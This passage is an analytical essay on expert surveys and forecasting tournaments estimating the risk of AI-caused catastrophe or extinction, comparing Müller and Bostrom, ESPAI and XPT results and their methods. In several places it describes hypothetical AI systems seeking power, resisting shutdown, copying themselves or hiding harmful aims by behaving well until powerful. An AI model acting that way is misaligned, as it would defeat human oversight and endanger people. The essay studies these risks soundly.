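The 19% also appears as the top of a range in *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a post on a forum about effective charity that put the risk at about 10%, or 5–19%. The post listed four sources: the 2008 survey, the *Stern Review*, a July 2018 Vox article by Liv Boeree, and a 2016 report by the institute and the Global Priorities Project. Boeree had written of a "5 to 19 percent chance of complete human extinction" this century, but the post's writer could not tell where the 5% came from.

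The four sources were not independent, because Boeree's article cited the 2008 survey and the 2016 report referred to both the survey and the *Stern Review*. Apart from the unexplained 5%, the range came from one modeling assumption and the median answer of an unknown number of people at one conference.

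## How good or bad AI would be: the 2012–13 answers beside later researcher surveys

The 2008 form asked only about disasters, but in 2012–13 Müller and Bostrom also asked about good outcomes. In their last question, they asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a machine that can carry out most human professions, would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The table gives each group's mean answers.

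| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI (theorists) | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI (general-intelligence researchers) | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN (Greek AI association) | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 (most cited authors) | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

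On average, respondents gave good outcomes a 52% probability and bad ones 31%. In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom present the 31% as the chance that superintelligence turns out badly, though the question was about HLMI and set no end date.

The AGI group gave catastrophe a higher probability than the other three groups did, though many of its members hoped to build machines with general intelligence. It also gave 28% to an extremely good outcome and only 12% to a neutral one. People who devote their careers to such machines presumably expect them to have large effects, good or bad.

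Müller and Bostrom contrast the "theoretical" groups, PT-AI and AGI, with the "technical" ones, EETN and TOP100. These labels fit badly, since most of the AGI group did technical work. PT-AI and AGI shared a link to the surveyors through conferences. One of the AGI group's two meetings, held about ten days before the poll, was titled "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence".

### Reweighting the 18%

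As with the dates, the overall figure depends on how much each group counts. The table recalculates it from the group means.

| Weighting | Existential catastrophe | Both bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 18% | 31% |
| Each group counts equally | 14% | 28% |
| By number of people invited | 12% | 25% |
| By replies, without the AGI group | 12% | 27% |
| By replies, EETN and TOP100 only | 7% | 20% |

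Weighting all four groups by their number of replies gives 17%, not the printed 18%, perhaps because some people skipped the question. The choice of groups changes the result far more. The relevant figure for what established AI researchers thought in 2013 is near 7%, though it comes from only 55 replies.

Groups with higher response rates also gave catastrophe a higher mean probability. EETN had a response rate of 10% and a mean of 6%, TOP100 had 29% and 8%, PT-AI had 49% and 18%, and AGI had 65% and 24%. This may be because the two conference groups, PT-AI and AGI, shared the surveyors' interests. But if worried people were also more likely to reply within each group, all four means are too high. Müller and Bostrom's check on non-respondents compared only predicted dates for HLMI, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

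### The same question in later surveys

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) repeated the question with two changes. It defined HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and it labeled the worst outcome "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2016 answers below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2022 answers from AI Impacts, and the 2023 answers from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

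| Outcome | 2012–13 mean | 2022 mean | 2023 mean | 2016 median | 2022 median | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 24% | 23% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 28% | 26% | 29% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 18% | 21% | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 17% | 18% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

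The usual figures for the worst outcome are 18% from Müller and Bostrom's survey and 5% from ESPAI. The first is a mean and the second a median, so comparing them exaggerates any fall in researchers' concern. The mean in the 2022 ESPAI survey was 14%, so only four points of the 13-point gap are a difference between means, and the other nine come from switching to the median. In the 2023 survey the mean was 9%, so nine points are a difference between means and four come from the switch.

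The mean is higher than the median because a minority gives very high answers. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), 9% of the 2022 respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 50%, up from 3% in 2016. Those 9% contribute at least 4.5 points to the mean of 14%. A quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of zero. The median was 5% in both years.

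Müller and Bostrom published no medians for this question. If the ratio of median to mean had been similar to those in the two ESPAI surveys, the median would have been between 6% and 10%. This is a rough guess, since the AGI group's answers may have been spread differently.

Much of the remaining gap between the means comes from who answered. ESPAI's respondents were authors at machine learning and AI venues, so the closest comparison is with EETN and TOP100. Those two groups' mean of 7% is lower than ESPAI's 14% and 9%. They also put the chance of a good outcome at 60% and a bad one at 20%, compared with 52% and 27% in ESPAI's 2023 survey. Worry seems to have grown among technical researchers since 2013, but the evidence is thin, because EETN and TOP100 had only 55 respondents between them and ESPAI's question was about a more capable machine, which could reasonably seem more dangerous.

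Other answers also point to growing concern. Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, and the median probability of an extremely good outcome halved.

The fall in the mean from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023 is harder to explain. Over the same period, researchers' predicted dates for HLMI moved 13 years closer. Part of the fall may be due to people leaving the 2022 survey early. Only 559 of the 738 participants answered this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If the 179 who didn't answer had all said zero, the 2022 mean would have been about 11%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the drop may reflect little change in opinion.

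The lowest median for the worst outcome is 2%, from 373 people in the 2019 survey of the same field (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Most of them answered about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, a definition closer to the 2012–13 one than ESPAI's is. The median may be lower because people see less danger in a machine that leaves some work to humans. Researchers may also have become more worried between 2019 and 2022, but the median was already 5% in 2016.

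### Asking about extinction directly

"Extremely bad" could cover disasters that humanity would survive, so from 2022 on the ESPAI team also asked about extinction directly. In 2023 each participant received one of three versions of the question, chosen at random, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Question in 2023 | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
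|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Worst of the five outcomes, for comparison | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The second question describes one way the event in the first could happen, so its probability can't be higher. Respondents still gave it a higher probability. The same thing happened in 2022, when about 150 people answered each version. AI Impacts suggested that the cause was either chance or the representativeness heuristic, the habit of rating a vivid, specific story as likelier than the general event that includes it. The result was the same in 2023 with samples over four times as large, so chance is a poor explanation.

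Everyone was asked the five-outcome question, so the 9% in the last row and the higher means above it come from largely the same people. The direct questions don't assume that HLMI will exist, which if anything should have lowered the answers. Respondents may have given the lower figure because they also had to assign probability to four other outcomes, or the word "extinction" may have raised their answers to the direct questions. Either way, a change of format moved the mean by a factor of nearly two, as large as the difference between the 2012–13 and 2023 means.

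Adding "within 100 years" lowered the mean by only about a tenth. Respondents who think AI could end humanity mostly seem to expect it fairly soon, if at all. If the 2012–13 respondents thought similarly, the missing end date in Müller and Bostrom's question probably didn't add much to the 18% result.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which another team questioned language researchers without asking for probabilities. Of 327 respondents, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The wording covers far more than extinction, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the concern as a product of ESPAI's questions.

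### Objections and replies

When the 2023 results appeared in January 2024, news outlets reported in headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Several AI researchers objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, answered a wider set of criticisms for AI Impacts in October 2025.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the survey and declined to take part. He said many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and objected to being told to assume that HLMI would exist. The five-outcome question does make that assumption, both in 2012–13 and in ESPAI. But the assumption doesn't explain the risk figures, because the direct questions don't make it and their medians were at least as high.

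Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and later regretted it, said it encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism and drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. The first criticism is fair, because one person might answer 5% while thinking of an engineered virus and another while thinking of a machine that escapes control, and nobody can check their reasoning. The second is weaker, because the survey also asked about more ordinary dangers. Of those asked, 86% rated false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of growing inequality.

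The headlines also overstated the answers. Half the respondents gave the median or less, and the questions covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Grace concedes that it isn't clear which of the two outcomes respondents had in mind, and that some wrote in risks other than extinction.

#### Who chose to answer

The 2023 ESPAI survey had a response rate of 15%. Grace replies that this is normal for a survey of its size, citing a review that found a median of 26% across 199 surveys but only about 10% for those sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers got 4%. This comparison shows that ESPAI was competently run, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample.

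Her evidence on people who dropped out is better. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and an average of 96% of people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even if the missing people had been the least worried, the median would still be 5%. This defense is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73% of participants finished.

A bigger problem is that another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering, some perhaps after seeing a mention of extinction on the third page. If all 492 would have given the worst outcome less than a 5% chance, the median would have fallen just below 5%. Most of the roughly 15,000 others who did not take part could not have known what the questions were, because the invitation was vague.

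But a small difference in opinion between people who replied and people who didn't would be enough to change the median. About 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. It might still be 3% or 4%, so the exact figure is doubtful, but this doesn't show that researchers see almost no risk.

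The ESPAI team found that respondents and non-respondents were fairly similar in region, seniority and other traits. This is only limited reassurance because most of those traits had little connection with people's answers about harm. The comparison does help with one objection from Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation and suspected that busy senior people would be less likely to respond. Researchers with over 1,000 citations did respond less often, at 69% of the average rate, but 59% of them gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as in the whole sample. The share fell slightly below half only among those with 20 or more years in their field.

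Mitchell also pointed out that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. The results therefore reflect the views of people who build AI systems, but perhaps not of those who study AI's effects on society.

Grace's best evidence against the idea that worried people were especially likely to take part comes from respondents who had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines "very little" or "a little" thought. Their median answer to the direct questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about the subject. The median for people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" was 9%.

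This result rules out the idea that AI safety campaigners produced the 5%. It can't show how many skeptics declined to take part, perhaps because they found the question silly. It also weakens the 5% as a forecast, because many of the answers came from people who had thought little about the question. The 9% from those who had thought more isn't clearly a better forecast, since worry may have led them to think about AI.

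In an appendix, Grace and colleagues give a much larger gap for the five-outcome question: 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject put more than 10% on the worst outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little about it. These numbers can't be right if only 38% of the whole sample gave at least 10%, because then only about 3% of the remaining respondents would have given that much, even though they had thought about the subject a moderate amount.

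All of this applies more strongly to the 2012–13 survey, because Müller and Bostrom hinted at the subject in the invitation and got two-thirds of their answers from the conference groups. They also did not record how much respondents had thought about harm.

#### Funders and small numbers

ESPAI's funding came partly from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as a leading threat to humanity. Critics suspect that this influenced the questions. Grace replies that such surveys are easy to fund, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The funders' interests may well explain why the survey asks about extinction at all, but they don't explain the answers well, because those came from thousands of people with no stake in the result. Anyone can reanalyze the published data.

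A more serious doubt is whether the "5%" should be taken literally. AI Impacts wrote in 2016 that it "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities". In the later experiment with lightning odds, college graduates' estimates were a tiny fraction of those other graduates had given as percentages, which gives the doubt some support. Grace replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be failed attempts to express tiny probabilities.

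She is probably right that few people who wrote 5% meant one in a million, but they may have meant only "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out". The same 5% appears in 2016, 2022 and 2023, in industry and academia, and with and without a time limit. It was also the median for AI in the 2008 survey, whose respondents mostly worked on other disasters. Most respondents had not calculated their answers, so this agreement looks more like people choosing the same round number for a small risk than evidence that the risk is 5%, and the difference between 5% and 2% deserves little weight.

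None of the objections changes the fact that about 1,000 published AI researchers gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance in 2023. That would be true even if everyone who didn't respond was a skeptic. Grace says a main purpose of the survey was to test the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and these answers show that the claim is false.

### Evidence that could come before a catastrophe

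An estimate of human extinction can't be scored while people are still alive, but it usually depends on beliefs about earlier events. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that some leading AI systems in 2043 will take actions to gain power. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 11% if they do and 1% if they don't, so her overall estimate is 5% (0.4 × 11% + 0.6 × 1%). By 2043 she should have revised that estimate to 11% or 1%, depending on what the systems did, even if no catastrophe has happened.

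Grace and colleagues collected such forecasts in 2023, asking how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits relevant to control. The median answer was below 50% for only one trait, seeking power. About six in ten respondents thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices.

That second forecast affects how much people can infer from good behavior. Years of harmless operation are fairly strong evidence that a system is safe if people can check why it acts as it does. Without that check, they are weaker evidence, because a system with harmful aims might behave just as well until it had the power to act on them.

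These forecasts would be more useful if researchers had also said how each result would change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Without that, if a system seeks power in 2043, it will show that some of them were wrong about the trait, but not how they should revise their estimate of the risk of extinction.

Survey teams could also improve the surveys before then. They could ask half the respondents for percentages and half for odds, to see whether AI researchers are as sensitive to the format as the public. They could also pay some of the people who ignore the first invitation much more than $50, which Grace suggests as a way to measure non-response.

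The existing data can also be used to check whether people who predict AI progress well are more or less worried about it. Each person in the 2023 survey predicted when AI would be able to do four tasks and gave a probability for the worst outcome, so analysts can compare the two as the predicted dates pass. Four predictions are weak evidence of one person's skill, but nearly 2,800 people took part. Being good at predicting these dates may not make someone good at judging the risk of catastrophe, although in a 2022 tournament the forecasters with the best short-range records were much less worried than the AI specialists.

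## The superforecaster tournament: lower risk estimates and its record so far

Those forecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The XPT asked 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change how likely various disasters were by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' records come from short-range questions, such as who would win a foreign election. A summary of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but it evidently swaps the two figures, since it also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI.

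### Four stages

An ordinary forecasting tournament suits this subject badly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. The Future of Humanity Institute, which had run the 2008 survey, published their paper. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when he looked for existing estimates, he found little beyond individuals' opinions and a survey at a conference where people had written down their forecasts very quickly. He probably meant the 2008 survey.

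The XPT took four months and had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their numbers after discussion.
3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for revisions again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could change its own a last time.

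Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and together they wrote more than five million words. Everyone answered the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers.

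Karger followed the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning.

Neither group was a random sample. The organizers recruited experts through universities, companies, think tanks and personal contacts. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. These selection effects may have pushed the estimates in both directions. Karger suspects that the most worried experts were too busy to take part, but three superforecasters told him they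 were staying away because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

### Rewards for forecasts about 2100

The organizers set money aside for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates under a scoring rule that rewards honesty. To reward persuasion, they also gave cash to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

A small prize paid in 2100 would motivate few people to work harder today, so for the long-range risk questions the organizers asked participants for three numbers: their own estimate, a prediction of the superforecasters' estimate, and a prediction of the experts' estimate. Only the two predictions earned money. Suppose an expert puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% but expects superforecasters to say 0.5%. Her pay depends on how close the 0.5% is to the superforecasters' actual answer. Her own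 5% estimate earns nothing, however carefully she made it.

This method, called reciprocal scoring, had done well in an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public. Some received money for predicting events accurately, others for predicting what superforecasters would say about the same events, and the rest had no incentive. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one. But those questions had answers within a short time. The method can also only work if the group whose answers people predict is well informed, and nobody knows whether superforecasters are well informed about 2100.

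The participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%. Hadshar says the lower figures would deserve more weight if skill at predicting others' answers correlates with accuracy about the distant future.

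The superforecasters may have been better at predicting other participants' forecasts because they thought alike. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so a skeptic will predict a group of skeptics well without any special insight. The superforecasters' lead came from predicting each other, and they did no better than the experts at predicting experts. They are also a fairly small community whose members had discussed forecasts together for years.

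### What the two groups predicted

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median estimates for AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, as Hadshar reports them.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
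| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined. The median expert across all fields gave 20% and 6%.

Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction through natural events such as asteroid strikes at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. These answers also show that participants could write very small numbers as percentages when they believed them. Switching from percentages to odds had a large effect on the public's answers, but the effect may therefore be weaker among these participants.

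The two groups differed less about when AI would become powerful than about what would follow. The superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system, defined in the question by a long list of abilities, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, and the experts expected this by 2038. But the AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters saw a 2% to 3% chance.

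The superforecasters apparently did not take "advanced AI" to mean AI that could fully replace people. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. That question defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that changes the world as profoundly as such AI would.

Participants who argued for low extinction estimates relied heavily on how hard it would be to kill almost everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that isolated tribes alone may have about 10,000 members, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. An AI trying to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, or could kill people as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop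 metal from corroding.

Four months of debate changed few minds, although the median AI expert's estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 6% to 3%. The median superforecaster's estimate fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the gap between the groups more than halved in percentage points. Karger doesn't put much weight on this, partly because the news at the time may have affected the experts. So many experts also dropped out that it is hard to measure how far the whole group would have moved.

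### Compared with 2008

The XPT is the closest match to the 2008 survey, because both asked for the probability that AI would kill a given number of people by 2100. The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe was 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people in 2022, which is similar to the billion deaths in the 2008 survey.

| Median estimate by 2100 | 2008 conference | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
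|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills about a billion people or more | 5% | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 5% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 19% | 1% | 6% |

The 2008 respondents' estimate for an AI catastrophe falls between those of the two XPT groups, but their extinction estimate is higher than both. Their two estimates were equal, whereas in the XPT the extinction estimate was only about a fifth of the catastrophe estimate among superforecasters and a quarter among AI experts. The argument about remote populations probably explains some of this difference. The XPT also counted disasters caused by less capable AI, such as a military system that starts a nuclear war, and many people would survive those.

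The remaining differences in wording can't explain why the XPT's extinction figures are lower. The XPT covered about 77 years rather than 91.5, but with a constant yearly risk, that would reduce the 2008 figures only from 5% to 4.2% and from 19% to 16%. Its broader definitions should have raised the estimates. The XPT counted an outcome as extinction even if up to 5,000 people survived, and it included AI of any kind, while the 2008 survey specified superintelligent AI.

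Who answered and how they answered probably matter more. The 2008 survey was an informal exercise at a conference on catastrophes, and blank answers were not counted. The XPT experts resemble that audience more than the superforecasters do, but even their total risk estimate is less than a third of the 2008 figure. Part of the drop may be due to nanotechnology weapons, which the 2008 survey listed separately and which received a median extinction estimate of 5%. In Hadshar's summary of the XPT debates on AI, tiny robots appear only as one of the tools an AI might use.

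However, AI made up a larger share of the estimated extinction risk in the XPT than in the 2008 survey. In 2008, the estimate for AI was about a quarter of the total for all causes. In the XPT, it was 38% among superforecasters and about half among experts. These shares are rough, because the causes overlap and the experts' total comes from specialists in all fields.

### The record to mid-2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes its September 2025 study of the 38 XPT questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by then. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests. Three covered MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for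 the world's best school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

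Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts had given the actual result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favor the experts by about 65 to one, but the same rapid improvement in language models drove all of them. The combined evidence is therefore much weaker, perhaps not much stronger than that from a single question, which favors the experts by between two and four to one.

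The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in AI, where this made their forecasts more accurate.

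Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have put them at about the third percentile of XPT participants.

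Individual participants, however, did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend. The results are a reasonable test of forecasting when little changes, but people's main disagreements about AI concern other conditions.

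The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### Do the misses discredit the low risk figures?

The superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, so they may also have underestimated its dangers. XPT teams justified low risk estimates partly by arguing that progress would be slow, because larger models might stop improving, AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and AI forecasters had a history of excessive optimism. The first argument has held up badly since 2022, and the last has been a poor guide. The superforecasters also placed more than nine-tenths of their extinction risk after 2050, compared with about two-thirds for the AI experts. If dangerous AI arrives decades earlier than they expected, it will have more years before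 2100 in which it could do harm.

Sarma and colleagues describe a separate series of forecasts, from 2021 to 2023, in which both superforecasters and AI experts also greatly underestimated progress on benchmarks including MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. This suggests that superforecasters repeatedly expected change to be slow, which could also affect their estimates of catastrophe. They may have largely overcome this tendency since, at least on timing. In 2026, superforecasters on the institute's LEAP panel gave slightly earlier dates for AGI than the experts did.

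In the survey after the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who replied gave a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the superforecasters and AI experts had to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median rose to 1% and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. These figures suggest that expecting AGI by 2070 would raise the superforecasters' estimate about fourfold, but the experts' estimate would still be six times as high.

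Even a factor of four may be too much, because the question that assumed AGI, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction from any cause, although the summary presents the answers as risk from AI. The medians of 1% and 6% match those the superforecasters and the experts as a whole had given for extinction from any cause without assuming AGI, so some respondents may have been repeating those numbers. In any case, the typical superforecaster could not consistently have given AI alone more than 1%.

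Most of the disagreement is therefore about what powerful AI would do. A gold medal in mathematics is little evidence of whether an AI would try to harm people, whether governments would stop it in time, or whether it could reach villages in Papua New Guinea. Greater capability does add to the risk, since a more capable system could invent better weapons and would be harder to stop. But someone who was badly wrong about when AI would win the medal can still be right that extinction is very hard to bring about.

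The lack of correlation between accuracy and worry fits this view, but supports it less strongly than it seems to. All the participants were good forecasters by ordinary standards, and only some of the 38 questions concerned AI. When people differ little in measured skill and chance affects the measurements, a real link between skill and views on extinction could easily go undetected. A year earlier, Karger had expected an unclear result because the participants most and least worried about AI had made very similar short-range forecasts, and questions on which the two groups agree can't show which group is right.

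The experts' figures also have problems. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the people most convinced of AI's dangers made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when events would not soon prove them wrong. That could be true of both sides, since neither moved the other much. But someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after some threshold would also make extreme forecasts only about the distant future.

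One reason to prefer the superforecasters was their record of accuracy, but after these misses their record on AI is worse than the specialists'. That makes 0.38% hard to defend as the best available estimate of extinction risk. The specialists' 3% isn't necessarily right either, because they also underestimated AI progress and the study doesn't test their beliefs about catastrophe. Clancy ran his analysis with both groups' figures and found that his conclusions about the value of science depended heavily on which he used. Using both is more informative than choosing one or averaging them, since the true risk could lie outside the range of both groups.

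More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but otherwise it will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

### Pairing the concerned with the skeptical

Some critics thought the XPT had failed to bring participants closer to agreement because they had too many topics to cover and too little engagement with each other. In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with AI as the only topic. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing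 and talking on video calls. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

Both groups estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The project defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because the skeptics had persuaded them.

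Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so the disagreement probably didn't come from misunderstanding. The participants also looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was a finding by METR, which measures AI's time horizons, or a similar body that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would be expected to bring the typical pair of opponents, who were 22.7 percentage points apart, only 1.2 points closer.

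The reason is partly arithmetical. Karger said that such a finding would raise the skeptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but that they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. For their beliefs to be consistent, their estimate without the finding must be about 0.09%, so they expected their estimate to change very little. If the finding did occur, they would have to revise their estimate much more than they had expected. The project also tested cruxes one at a time, and several surprises in the same direction could change more minds than any single one.

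The disagreement between the two groups turned out to depend little on progress in many AI abilities or on AI's near-term economic effects. This is further evidence that the Olympiad result should not settle the argument about extinction. The skeptics cared more about demonstrations of AI seeking power and about new lethal technologies, while the concerned group cared more about whether researchers were learning to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Evidence that would reassure one group might therefore not reassure the other.

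The groups agreed on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then. The skeptics also gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

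They still disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant field, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for it, and how well society would respond. Asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the skeptics gave 2450. The skeptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work for centuries before it displaced them in this way. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many tasks would continue to require people.

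The two groups started from different assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants thought of the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. There is historical support for both views, and neither group could show that its comparison was the right one for AI.

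Some skeptics with low estimates still took the risk seriously. One wrote that a 1% risk was high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance of losing most of humanity and a 25% chance. The XPT's superforecasters had shown a similar attitude. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers, they gave AI the largest share, as the experts did. They put nuclear weapons first only when the survey after the tournament asked them to allocate $50 billion from scratch.
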